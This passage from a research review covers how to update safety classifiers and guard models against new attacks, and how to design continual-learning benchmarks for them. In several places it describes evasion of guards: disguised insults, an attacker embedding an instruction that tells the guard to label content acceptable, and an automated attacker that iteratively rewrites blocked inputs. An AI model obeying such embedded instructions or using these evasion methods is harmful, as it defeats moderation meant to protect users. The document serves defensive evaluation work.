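OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how well the models follow several policies at once. The 120b model was right 46.3% of the time and the 20b model 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 Thinking. An answer counts only if the model is right under every policy included, so these figures understate its accuracy on a single policy. For example, a model that was 85% accurate on each of five unrelated policies would score about 44%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can't work out the accuracy on a single one.

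OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform policy-reading models. Policy-reading models are also too slow and expensive to run on everything, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to decide which content its internal version should assess. This brings the original problem back, because if the small classifier doesn't flag "id10t" as suspicious, the comment never reaches the policy-reading model.

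Even when the model sees the comment, a clear rule against insults helps little unless the model can decode the disguise. DynEscape's disguises made even GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, much less accurate. OpenAI's jailbreak tests don't establish how well gpt-oss-safeguard would handle such disguises, because they measure whether the model gives harmful answers in a chat, not whether it classifies disguised content correctly.

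An attacker could also address the guard directly, for example by adding an instruction to label the comment as acceptable. OpenAI tested a similar conflict, in which a user's message tried to make the model output a forbidden phrase. The larger model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, both worse than the models they were built from. This was again a chat test, but the results are a good reason to test for such attacks before relying on a written policy.

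### PolicyShiftBench

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image guard models change their verdicts when the policy changes. Its benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, has 265 images and 28 policies. The policies combine seven types of risk with settings such as medical education or strict family protection. For example, a medical policy might allow a nude image in a textbook, while a family policy would block it.

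To create the labels, three AI models recorded simple facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting. A program took the majority answer for each fact and applied the policy's rules. Each of the 2,000 test prompts combines an image with one policy for each of seven types of risk, and the correct answer is to block the image if any policy forbids it.

The Policy Shift Score uses pairs of prompts with the same image but opposite correct verdicts. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both prompts correctly. The score is the average of the shares of correct pairs calculated for each image and type of risk. A model that ignores the policy gives both prompts the same verdict, so it scores zero even if it recognises nudity or weapons well.

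| Model | F1, familiar policies | F1, new policies | Shift score, familiar policies | Shift score, new policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 29.2 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 61.5 | 54.2 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 67.0 | 74.2 | 45.4 | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 85.6 | 47.8 | 79.0 | 50.5 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8 | 67.0 | 73.8 | 70.4 |

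"Familiar" policies come from the families that Song and colleagues used to train their own model, PolicyShiftGuard. The six existing guard models they tested averaged between 1.6 and 10.5 on the shift score. Tossing a coin for each verdict would get both sides of a pair right 25% of the time, so these guards mostly gave the same answer whatever the policy was. Ordinary F1 scores don't reflect this, as GuardReasoner's results show.

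PolicyShiftGuard does much better because it trains on such pairs. For each image, one policy q⁺ requires blocking and another policy q⁻ allows the image. An extra loss term penalises the model unless its score for "block" is higher under the first policy by at least a margin m:

L_pair = max(0, m − [s(block | q⁺) − s(block | q⁻)])

Without this term, the 7-billion-parameter version's average F1 was 59.2 instead of 76.9. It had scored 72.9 before this stage of training, so training on more examples without the paired comparison made it worse.

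The new policies are the more relevant test for an operator about to change a rule. PolicyShiftGuard-7B still has the best shift score on them, but its F1 falls by almost 20 points and is lower than Gemini's. The smaller version's F1 falls by nearly 38 points. Rewriting the policy can therefore still require new training if the rule is unlike those the model has learned to follow. The benchmark covers only still images and mostly English policies, and it doesn't test disguised content.

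### Looking up stored attacks

A third option is to store known attacks and compare each new input with them. In a simple version, the system flags an input x if its embedding is close enough to that of any stored attack aᵢ:

maxᵢ cos(φ(x), φ(aᵢ)) > τ

Here φ gives a text's embedding and τ is the threshold. An operator can add an attack within minutes of seeing it, without training, and can delete an example just as easily. Song and colleagues mention an image guard that uses a related idea, basing its predictions on precedents.

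If the threshold τ and the embedding model stay fixed, adding an attack to the collection can raise the maximum similarity but can't lower it. Recall therefore doesn't fall as the collection grows, but the false-positive rate can only stay the same or rise. Adding more classifiers causes a similar problem.

The main weakness is that a reworded or encoded version of an attack may have a very different embedding, and lowering τ to catch it also catches harmless text. SESG's safe and dangerous advice about a gas leak, for example, would probably have similar embeddings. Fine-tuning on generated variations worked better in *Rapid Response*.

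Tehabsim and colleagues found that in more complicated systems, such as the detector MTK, changing the stored examples can also reduce recall on other attacks.

Lookup is therefore most useful against exact or nearly exact copies, such as a jailbreak that thousands of people paste from the same website. It can block these while the operator prepares a better update.

### Choosing between the options

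No study has compared all these options on the same stream of attacks, so the recommendations below are a judgement based on separate experiments.

| Change | Old data | Response needed within | Best option to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| New disguise, small classifier | Available | Days | Retrain on all data |
| New disguises every week, or a large model | Available | Days | Continue training with replay, and sample new examples more often |
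| New disguise | Only a small sample allowed | Days | Replay the sample, with harmful and acceptable examples from each domain |
| New threat, downloaded guard model | Never available | Days | Keep the guard unchanged and add a second classifier |
| One attack copied word for word | Not needed | Minutes | Look up stored attacks |
| New attack with many variants | Available | Hours | Quick update on generated variations and harmless prompts in the same form, then full retraining |
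| Changed rule, moderate traffic | Labels out of date | Hours | Edit the policy of a policy-reading model, and test cases on both sides of the new rule |
| Changed rule, very high traffic | Available for relabelling | Weeks | Relabel the affected data and retrain a small classifier |

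## How should a benchmark for updatable safety classifiers be designed?

To compare the options in the table above, researchers would have to test them all on one stream of attacks, and the way they build that test can determine which option looks best. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, gave an early demonstration of this. They argue that a fair test has five features:

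- later inputs resemble earlier ones closely enough to cause confident mistakes
- all tasks share one set of outputs
- the model gets no task label at test time
- the model can't freely retrain on old tasks
- there are more than two tasks

On the digit pairs of Split MNIST, EWC and a related method, variational continual learning, both forgot every pair except the last when the network had to choose among all ten digits. Both did well when the network had separate outputs for each pair or was given the pair that a test image came from. A researcher who ran only these easier versions could have concluded that EWC had solved the problem of forgetting. The harder version is class-incremental, so a safety classifier with two fixed labels may forget less, but the choice of test could mislead researchers in the same way.

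The first feature, resemblance between new and old inputs, is easy to overlook. In Permuted MNIST, a popular benchmark that scrambles the pixels differently for each task, new images look nothing like old ones, and almost every published method does well. A toxicity benchmark would have the same weakness if each domain used a different secret code. It needs cases like the harmless comment about Ke$ha, which resembles a disguised insult from an earlier domain.

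### What counts as a domain

Measured forgetting depends on how a benchmark divides its data into domains, even when the classifier and its verdicts are the same. The toxicity filter from the section on measurement had 14 points of forgetting over three domains: plain insults, digits for letters and coded slang. If the first two were merged, average accuracy on the combined domain would be 83% after the second round and 75% at the end, so forgetting would be 8 points. If the last two were merged instead, plain insults would be the only old domain, and forgetting would be 20 points.

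*Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can happen even when a method ignores the boundaries during training. But many methods use them. EWC calculates its importance scores at a boundary, LwF copies the old model there, and replay may use boundaries to decide what to store. For these methods, moving a boundary also changes the classifier.

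*Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* (Filat, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect using 40 weeks of internet traffic. The researchers trained a model to forecast one feature of the traffic and divided the same data into periods of 9, 30 or 44 days. The table shows forgetting as the average rise in forecasting error on earlier periods, so negative values mean an improvement.

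| Method | 9-day periods | 30-day periods | 44-day periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.11 | 5.71 |
| Replay | 0.20 | −0.01 | 2.15 |
| EWC | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| LwF | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.54 |

Average errors ranged from 10 to 31 on the same scale. There was almost no forgetting to prevent with the shorter periods, but EWC and LwF looked very useful with 44-day periods. The size of the effect is uncertain because the 44-day version has only about six periods and the table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Filat and colleagues also rescaled the data separately within each period, so the errors in different columns aren't fully comparable.

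One proposed check, which requires no training, is to move each boundary by up to a day and measure how much the differences between periods change. By this measure, the 44-day version was the most stable of the three, although its forgetting scores were the most extreme. The check can therefore identify fragile boundaries, but it can't show that a particular period length is representative.

If a program creates the attacks, it makes sense to define each domain by attack technique and publish the rule. For dated traffic, researchers should repeat the test with at least two period lengths and report recall for each attack type, which doesn't depend on where a period ends.

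### One rule for the labels

If a benchmark pools datasets that define harm differently, it can count a classifier's use of the newest definition as forgetting. This probably happened with the offensive and hateful tweets in Omrani and colleagues' sequence.

Designers can check whether sources are labeled consistently by writing one policy and having annotators apply it to a sample of, say, 200 items from each source. If the new labels often contradict a source's own, they should relabel that source completely or leave it out. They should also search for identical texts with opposite labels. They should test policy changes separately, using a test in which the correct labels change.

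### The order of domains

Nine domains can arrive in 362,880 orders. Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Lie of the Average*, criticise the common practice of testing only three to five random orders. They split six classes of photographs into three rounds of two, in all 90 possible ways, and one method's accuracy varied by up to 20 points. Samples of three of these sequences tended to understate the spread. But three fixed rounds can be ordered in only six ways, so part of the variation must come from which classes share a round.

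Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, isolated the effect of order more cleanly. They trained models to predict how road users move in four kinds of road layout, testing four methods on all 24 orders of the layouts, with three runs of each. Order explained 65% to 91% of the variation in backward transfer and in the error on the newest layout. But 90% to 99% of that effect depended on which layout came first, because the model learned badly when it started from scratch on the smallest dataset.

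Two orders that differed only in their last two layouts produced exactly opposite rankings of the four methods. Li and colleagues traced both rankings to chance differences between runs on the first layout, before the orders diverged. In most orders, the best method's lead on these measures was smaller than the typical variation between runs.

Some formulas also exaggerate a bad start. If a paper averages backward transfer over every later step, the first of four domains has a weight of

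(1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 11/18,

or 61%. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's version, which looks only at the end of training, its weight is one third.

A safety benchmark can avoid most of this problem by starting every sequence from the same classifier, already trained on a large general dataset. Operators usually have such a classifier. DynEscape's results suggest that the order of domains may still matter, since its domains were equally large and its detectors started from a pretrained model.

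Sampling domain orders at random is an inefficient way to find the bad ones. Three random orders have a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of including at least one from the worst tenth, and 11 have a 69% chance. *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (2026), which studies whether the ranking of methods depends on how much of the network they train, tests every method on the same 11 orders.

Lai and colleagues instead build one easy and one hard order, based on how similar neighbouring rounds are, and add a random order. They estimate similarity from the names of the classes, which wouldn't work for a safety classifier because every round has the same two classes, "harmful" and "acceptable". A benchmark for safety classifiers could estimate it from a table of how well detectors transfer between disguises, such as DynEscape's.

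With eight domains, a designer can cover the main possibilities in eight orders. The first order is 1, 2, 8, 3, 7, 4, 6, 5, and each later order adds 1 to every number, with 8 becoming 1. Every domain then comes first once, comes last once, and directly follows each of the others once. Researchers should run each order at least three times, to separate the effect of order from chance, and report the worst order as well as the average.

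### Whether to announce the boundaries

Most benchmarks tell the method when a new domain starts, which favours methods that rely on this information, although some of them may be able to detect the change themselves. Farquhar and Gal found that the uncertainty of one replay-based model rose sharply at the start of each new task. But they used images that changed abruptly between tasks, and new threats in ordinary language may go unnoticed, as they did with AdaptiveGuard.

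The best solution is to run the test in two versions. In the first, each domain arrives in a separate, announced block. In the second, the new domain makes up most of a round, older domains make up the rest, and nothing is announced. The difference in recall between the two shows how much a method relies on information that an operator may not have.

### Harmless items in every domain

Test data need harmless items in the same form as the attacks, for the same reason that training data do. BrowseSafe++ shows that a test on attacks alone can miss a high false-alarm rate. The figures that Chen and colleagues report for HTML pages imply that Claude Haiku 4.5 caught about 98% of attacks but also flagged 67% of clean pages. Llama 3.1 8B caught 11% of attacks and flagged 1.4% of clean pages.

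The source of the harmless test items also matters. Shire and Kim expanded their detectors' training data with harmless prompts that resemble attacks. This nearly eliminated false alarms on specially written test prompts of the same kind, but most false alarms on harmless prompts from public datasets remained. At least half of a benchmark's harmless test items should therefore come from a source not used in the training data.

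### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage means that a classifier has already received information about the test items. Domain-incremental benchmarks are especially prone to it because one source comment can appear in several domains.

Suppose a designer disguises the same comments in nine ways and then splits each domain at random, using 60% of the comments for training. The chance that a comment in one domain's test set is missing from all eight other training sets is 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. Nearly every test comment would therefore also appear in training under another disguise. The classifier could do well by memorizing which comments were toxic, without learning to read the disguises.

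DynEscape avoids this by using different comments for each disguise, but some of its domains contain easier comments than others. It is better to divide the source comments into training and test groups before disguising them. Every domain can then use the same test comments, which makes recall scores comparable across domains, and none of those comments appears in training. Attack templates should be divided the same way. Shire and Kim keep prompts derived from the same seed on one side of the split.

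The classifier's pretrained model may also have been trained on some of the test set, because Jigsaw's comments and labels have been public for years. To check, researchers can collect a few hundred comments written after the model's release, disguise them in the same way and compare the scores. A clearly lower score on the new comments would suggest leakage, although those comments might simply be harder. Keeping part of the test set private and replacing it from time to time also help.

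### Budgets and reference lines

A comparison is unfair if one method can store more examples or train for longer than another. The memory budget should count stored features and copies of old models as well as stored comments. The compute budget should count the compute used to generate examples and to run any extra model at test time, such as the one that writes ContiGuard's hints.

A benchmark should test methods at more than one budget, because the best method may change with the budget, as DyTox's collapse without stored images suggests. Testing with no memory, a small memory and all the old data would cover most operators' situations. For compute, Farquhar and Gal recommend plotting accuracy against training time for many settings of each method. In their own test, VCL was inaccurate at every setting, while the replay method was more accurate but always slow.

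Five reference lines would make the results much easier to interpret:

- no update at all
- sequential fine-tuning
- plain replay with the same memory and compute
- joint training on all the data
- a separate classifier for each domain, with the correct domain given

The first line shows when updates do more harm than good, as sequential fine-tuning did on the easy sequence of deepfakes. Yang and colleagues included guards without updates when they tested AdaptiveGuard. The last line shows how much performance a method loses when it isn't given the domain.

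Researchers need to tune these baselines as carefully as their own method, with the same number of trials and several random seeds. The unexplained 14-point change in DynEscape's score for sequential fine-tuning shows how much a comparison can depend on one baseline. Researchers should also tune every method on a separate sequence of domains, because an operator can't choose settings by looking at future attacks.

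### Unseen domains and returning domains

A benchmark should include at least one domain that no method ever trains on, to test how the classifier handles the next attack before an update is available. Two would be better, one that resembles a training domain and one that doesn't, because results on a single domain can be misleading. If DynEscape had held back only Distract, a detector trained on Authorization would have looked excellent, while one trained on Insert would have done no better than chance.

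Old attacks also return, and few benchmarks test for this. A benchmark can do so by bringing back the first domain at the end of the sequence, with new comments. Measuring recall before any further training shows how exposed users would be on the day the attack returns.

They then train the classifier on 20 examples from that domain and measure recall again. For comparison, they give the same 20 examples to a classifier that was trained on all the other domains but never on this one. If the first classifier reaches much higher recall, it had retained useful information about the domain even though its recall had fallen. An operator could then restore protection quickly with a few stored examples.

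### Attackers who respond to the update

A fixed test set can't show what happens when an attacker tries again. If a classifier blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 64 times has a 47% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁴) of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failure should succeed more often than this.

A benchmark could test classifiers with an automated attacker like the one Chen and colleagues built for browser agents. After each failed attack, one model works out why it failed, and another revises it. The system also keeps a varied archive of earlier attempts so that it doesn't get stuck on one approach. For a classifier, the attacker could receive only the verdict, "blocked" or "allowed", since a real user would rarely see the score. People must then check that the rewrites that got through are still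 harmful.

This test should be separate from the main comparison. If attackers respond to each method's updates, every method faces a different sequence of attacks, so researchers can't compare forgetting on the same items. Korte and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI agents, whose behaviour partly determines the data they see. Giving every classifier the same harmful requests and every attacker the same number of attempts makes the results reasonably comparable.

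### How many test items are needed

For a recall or false-positive rate p measured on n items, the 95% margin of error is approximately

m = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

DynEscape has 647 harmful test comments for each disguise. If measured recall is 80%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 · √(0.8 · 0.2/647), or about ±3 points. This sample is large enough to detect a collapse in recall, but too small to separate two methods that differ by one point.

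False-positive rates need much larger test sets because the rates that matter are so low. Solving the formula for n gives

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p)/m².

A benchmark needs about 9,500 harmless items to measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points at 95% confidence (1.96² · 0.01 · 0.99/0.002²). With DynEscape's 647 harmless comments per disguise, the margin would be nearly 0.8 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.8%.

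Developers can measure a change in recall more precisely by using the same items before and after an update. Suppose the updated filter misses b = 40 of the 647 comments that it used to catch, and catches c = 10 that it used to miss. Recall falls by 30/647, or 4.6 points, and the margin for this drop is

1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n,

which is 2.1 points. With two separate test sets of 647 comments, it would be more than 4 points.

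These formulas assume that test items are independent. Ten paraphrases of one jailbreak give a developer less information than ten different jailbreaks, so the real margins are wider when many items share a template. The formulas also leave out the variation between training runs, so a benchmark needs repeated runs as well as large test sets.

### An example specification

The following benchmark would test a small English toxicity filter. Its numbers are a starting point, and an operator with different risks would choose others.

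| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Starting point | One classifier, trained on 50,000 plain comments, for all methods |
| Labels | "Harmful" or "acceptable" under one written policy |
| Eight training domains | Inserted symbols, repeated letters, swapped letters, look-alike characters, masked letters, slang abbreviations, added introductions, mixed languages |
| Two unseen domains | Deleted letters (similar to swapped letters) and insults written with emoji |
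| Training data | 3,000 comments per domain, half of them harmful, with no source comment used twice |
| Harmful test data | The same 1,500 source comments in plain form and under all ten disguises |
| Harmless test data | 1,200 different comments for each of the eleven forms, half from a source not used in training |
| Orders | The eight orders described above, with three runs of each |
| Boundaries | Announced in one version; mixed and unannounced in the other |
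| Memory | None, 20 examples per domain (half of them harmful), or all old data |
| Compute | At most 30,000 training examples processed per update, including replayed ones, with distillation and generation counted at their real cost |
| Reference lines | The five listed above, with joint training exempt from the budgets |
| Threshold | One for all domains, set for a 1% false-positive rate on a separate set of 10,800 harmless comments, 1,200 from each form except the two unseen ones |
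| Returning domain | The first domain in each order, tested before and after training on 20 new examples |
| Responsive attacker | 20 attempts on each of 500 harmful comments, with only the verdict as feedback |

The harmful test comments are the same in every domain, so that differences in recall come from the disguise. The harmless comments are all different, because nine versions of one comment would give a less precise overall false-positive rate than nine separate comments. The benchmark's organisers keep the comments used to set the threshold private and give developers only the threshold itself, because developers could otherwise use these comments as extra memory.

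For every order and run, researchers publish one matrix of recall and one of false-positive rates. Each has nine rows, for the starting classifier and its eight updates, and eleven columns, for plain comments, the training domains and the unseen domains. They also publish results with the previous threshold. Like Shire and Kim, they publish a checksum for each data file so that others can confirm they have the same version.

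An updated classifier passes if it meets all three conditions:

- it catches at least 1,230 of the 1,500 harmful comments (82%) in plain form and in every domain it has trained on so far
- it flags no more than 1.3% of the 10,800 harmless test comments outside the unseen domains
- it flags no more than 3% of the harmless comments in any domain it has trained on

The recall requirement is 82%, two points above the lowest acceptable level of 80%, to allow for sampling error. A classifier whose true recall in an old domain is only 80% has about a 3% chance of reaching 82%. A classifier whose true recall is 84% in all nine forms has at most about a 16% chance of falling below 82% in at least one of them. If its true recall is 85% in all nine, that chance is below 1%. The 1.3% limit also allows for error, both in setting the threshold and in testing it.

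A fixed minimum for recall is safer than a limit on how much it may fall per update, such as the 5-point drop at which Ming and colleagues take corrective action. If each of five updates lowers recall by 4 points, none exceeds that limit, but recall still falls by 20 points in total.

Each method produces 192 updated classifiers (eight updates in each of 24 runs), and its main result is the share that pass. Before comparing methods, the designers should check that joint training passes. If it doesn't, the labels may be unreliable or the minimum may be too high for these comments, and another method's failure would be weak evidence of forgetting.
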